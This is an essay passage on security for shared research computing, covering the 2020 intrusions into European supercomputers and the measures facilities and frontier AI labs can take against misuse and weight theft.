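Open research computing has already had a serious security failure. In May 2020, at least a dozen organisations in Britain, Germany and Switzerland had to disable systems after intruders got in, according to Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks*. Covid-19 research had been given priority on many of the machines. ARCHER, Britain's national research supercomputer, went out of service. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reports that the Jülich centre in Germany shut down three machines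 and that five clusters in Baden-Württemberg became unavailable.

The intruders moved between sites through users who had accounts at several of them. Researchers often log in with a stored digital key to avoid typing a password. Someone who took over an account at one centre could find keys there that gave access to the user's accounts at other centres. Administrators couldn't tell whether a user had protected a key kept elsewhere, so each centre depended on the security of systems it didn't run.

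*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) describes the response Davenport led at the University of Bath. The first warning reached his team late on a Monday night, in an email with a vague subject line. By Wednesday afternoon they believed the intruders had got into Bath's machine, and they took it offline for nine days. Spam filters caught the team's own messages about the incident. ARCHER's operators had heard about the German break-ins through their hardware supplier, and some British centres kept what they knew to themselves.

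The press reported that the intruders wanted to mine cryptocurrency. Davenport suspects this was a cover and writes that people without access to classified information still don't know how the attack worked.

When ARCHER came back online, it required every user to have both a protected key and a password. Bath made anyone who had been active during the attack change their password. Cologne's university computing centre found no sign of intruders but also asked its users to change their passwords (RRZK, *High performance computers under attack all over Europe*, 2020). Bath's next machine had paired front-end computers, which allow one to be updated while people work on the other. Davenport still thinks that the login system is unfit for use where attackers may already be inside, and that Britain needs better emergency communication between centres.

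These were open academic machines, so the episode gives little evidence of how well an isolated laboratory would hold up. It is very relevant to NAIRR and EuroHPC, which give researchers access to many centres. Such a pool should require a separate login for each site and have one emergency contact list that somebody tests. Bath's rule against keeping sensitive data on its supercomputer also limited what the intruders could take, and other open facilities could adopt the same rule.

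### Approved users with harmful aims

The 2020 intruders used other people's accounts, but a user could also get an account honestly and then adapt a model for hacking or designing a pathogen. A facility can make this harder in several ways, all of which burden legitimate users.

The usual first step is to check applicants. EuroHPC admits users based in the EU or in a participating country. The NAIRR pilot admits researchers and educators at American institutions, and small companies with federal grants. These rules mostly make sure that the taxpayers who fund the machines benefit from them, and reveal little about applicants' intentions. A background check would reveal more, but very few applicants are dangerous, so most of the people it flagged would be innocent. Suppose 10,000 people apply in a year and two of them mean harm. A check that catches 90 percent of dangerous applicants and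 wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would probably catch both, along with about 100 innocent people. Many of the innocent people flagged would be foreigners whose records are hard to verify. The check would also miss a stolen account, or a user who turned to crime after approval.

Both programmes also review larger projects, mainly for scientific and technical soundness. Reviewers judging whether a project will work may not consider what else it could be used for, so applications in a few fields, such as virology and computer security, should also go to a specialist in misuse. This would add weeks of delay and expose applicants' unpublished ideas to more people. It wouldn't catch applicants who described their project falsely or changed it later. Small requests get the least scrutiny because they are meant to be answered quickly.

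Limiting large training runs prevents only some kinds of misuse. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At the useful speed of an H100, the 50,000 chip-hours that a company can get through EuroHPC's fast procedure provide about 7 × 10^22 operations. That is very little for training a chatbot but close to the order's threshold for biological models. A facility therefore needs different limits for different subjects, and it has to add up each user's allocations, since two such grants would exceed the biological threshold. A lower limit for biology would make researchers with harmless genetics projects wait for approval. No reasonable limit would apply to someone who downloaded a trained model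 and adapted it, because that takes so little compute.

A facility can also log what its users do. Basic records of who ran which program, when, and on how many chips barely burden users. They help investigators after an incident but seldom reveal a program's purpose beforehand, because code for studying a virus looks much the same whatever the user intends. Inspecting the data and models would reveal more, but it would drive away companies with trade secrets and hospitals with patient records. Inspection also conflicts with confidential computing, a security measure RAND recommends, in which the hardware protects data even while a program is using it. This makes theft harder, but it can also prevent the facility's staff from seeing what a user is training. In 2020, intruders at one centre left behind software that was probably meant to alter log files, so a facility should keep a copy of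 its logs on a separate machine.

A pool could also restrict only the most hazardous biological data. The developers of Evo 2, a model released in 2025 and trained on DNA from across the tree of life, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants. This made the model worse at tasks involving those viruses, including some that matter to vaccine researchers. The developers released the weights, so others can train the model further on the missing data. Many viral genomes are also in public databases, and a pool cannot withdraw them. Restrictions would do more good for new data, especially experimental results on what makes a pathogen more dangerous. A pool could reserve such data for vetted projects in a secure environment.

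A sensible facility would save most of these controls for large requests and dangerous subjects. A student who wants 100 chip-hours for a weather model, for example, would not need an interview.

### What a secure laboratory can still publish

A laboratory that trains frontier models may have to withhold its weights, unlike CERN, which can publish its results because rival physicists can't use them to hurt anyone. The laboratory can't reverse a decision to release its weights, because guarding its own copy is pointless once others have copies.

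Withholding the weights doesn't keep everything secret. According to another RAND report, on algorithmic insights, methods also exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation. Developers can reduce these leaks but can't confine the knowledge to one server. Safety research is also sometimes hard to distinguish from capability research, because a method that makes training more reliable may also make it cheaper.

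If a laboratory kept its safety research secret, other developers could not use it. The laboratory could publish its tests, its failures and its methods for making models safer by default, while withholding model weights and cheaper ways to train powerful models. A panel that included outsiders could decide doubtful cases and set a date for reviewing each decision to withhold. Without these reviews, managers could use security as an excuse to hide their mistakes.

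Sharing the finished models is harder. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and his co-authors, warns that wider access can also spread danger. Even AI meant for protective work, such as repairing weaknesses in power grids or detecting disinformation, would probably come from very capable general-purpose systems, which could do exceptional harm if misused. The paper therefore suggests restricting the movement of model weights.

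A laboratory could keep the weights and let members use the models through its servers. Ho and his co-authors caution that users can sometimes imitate a model by studying its answers, and that every system that serves a model is another place it can be stolen from. Serving the models is still much safer than handing out copies, because the laboratory can cut off a member that misuses its access. But because it could be cut off, a country that joined to escape its dependence on American servers may not find the offer very attractive.
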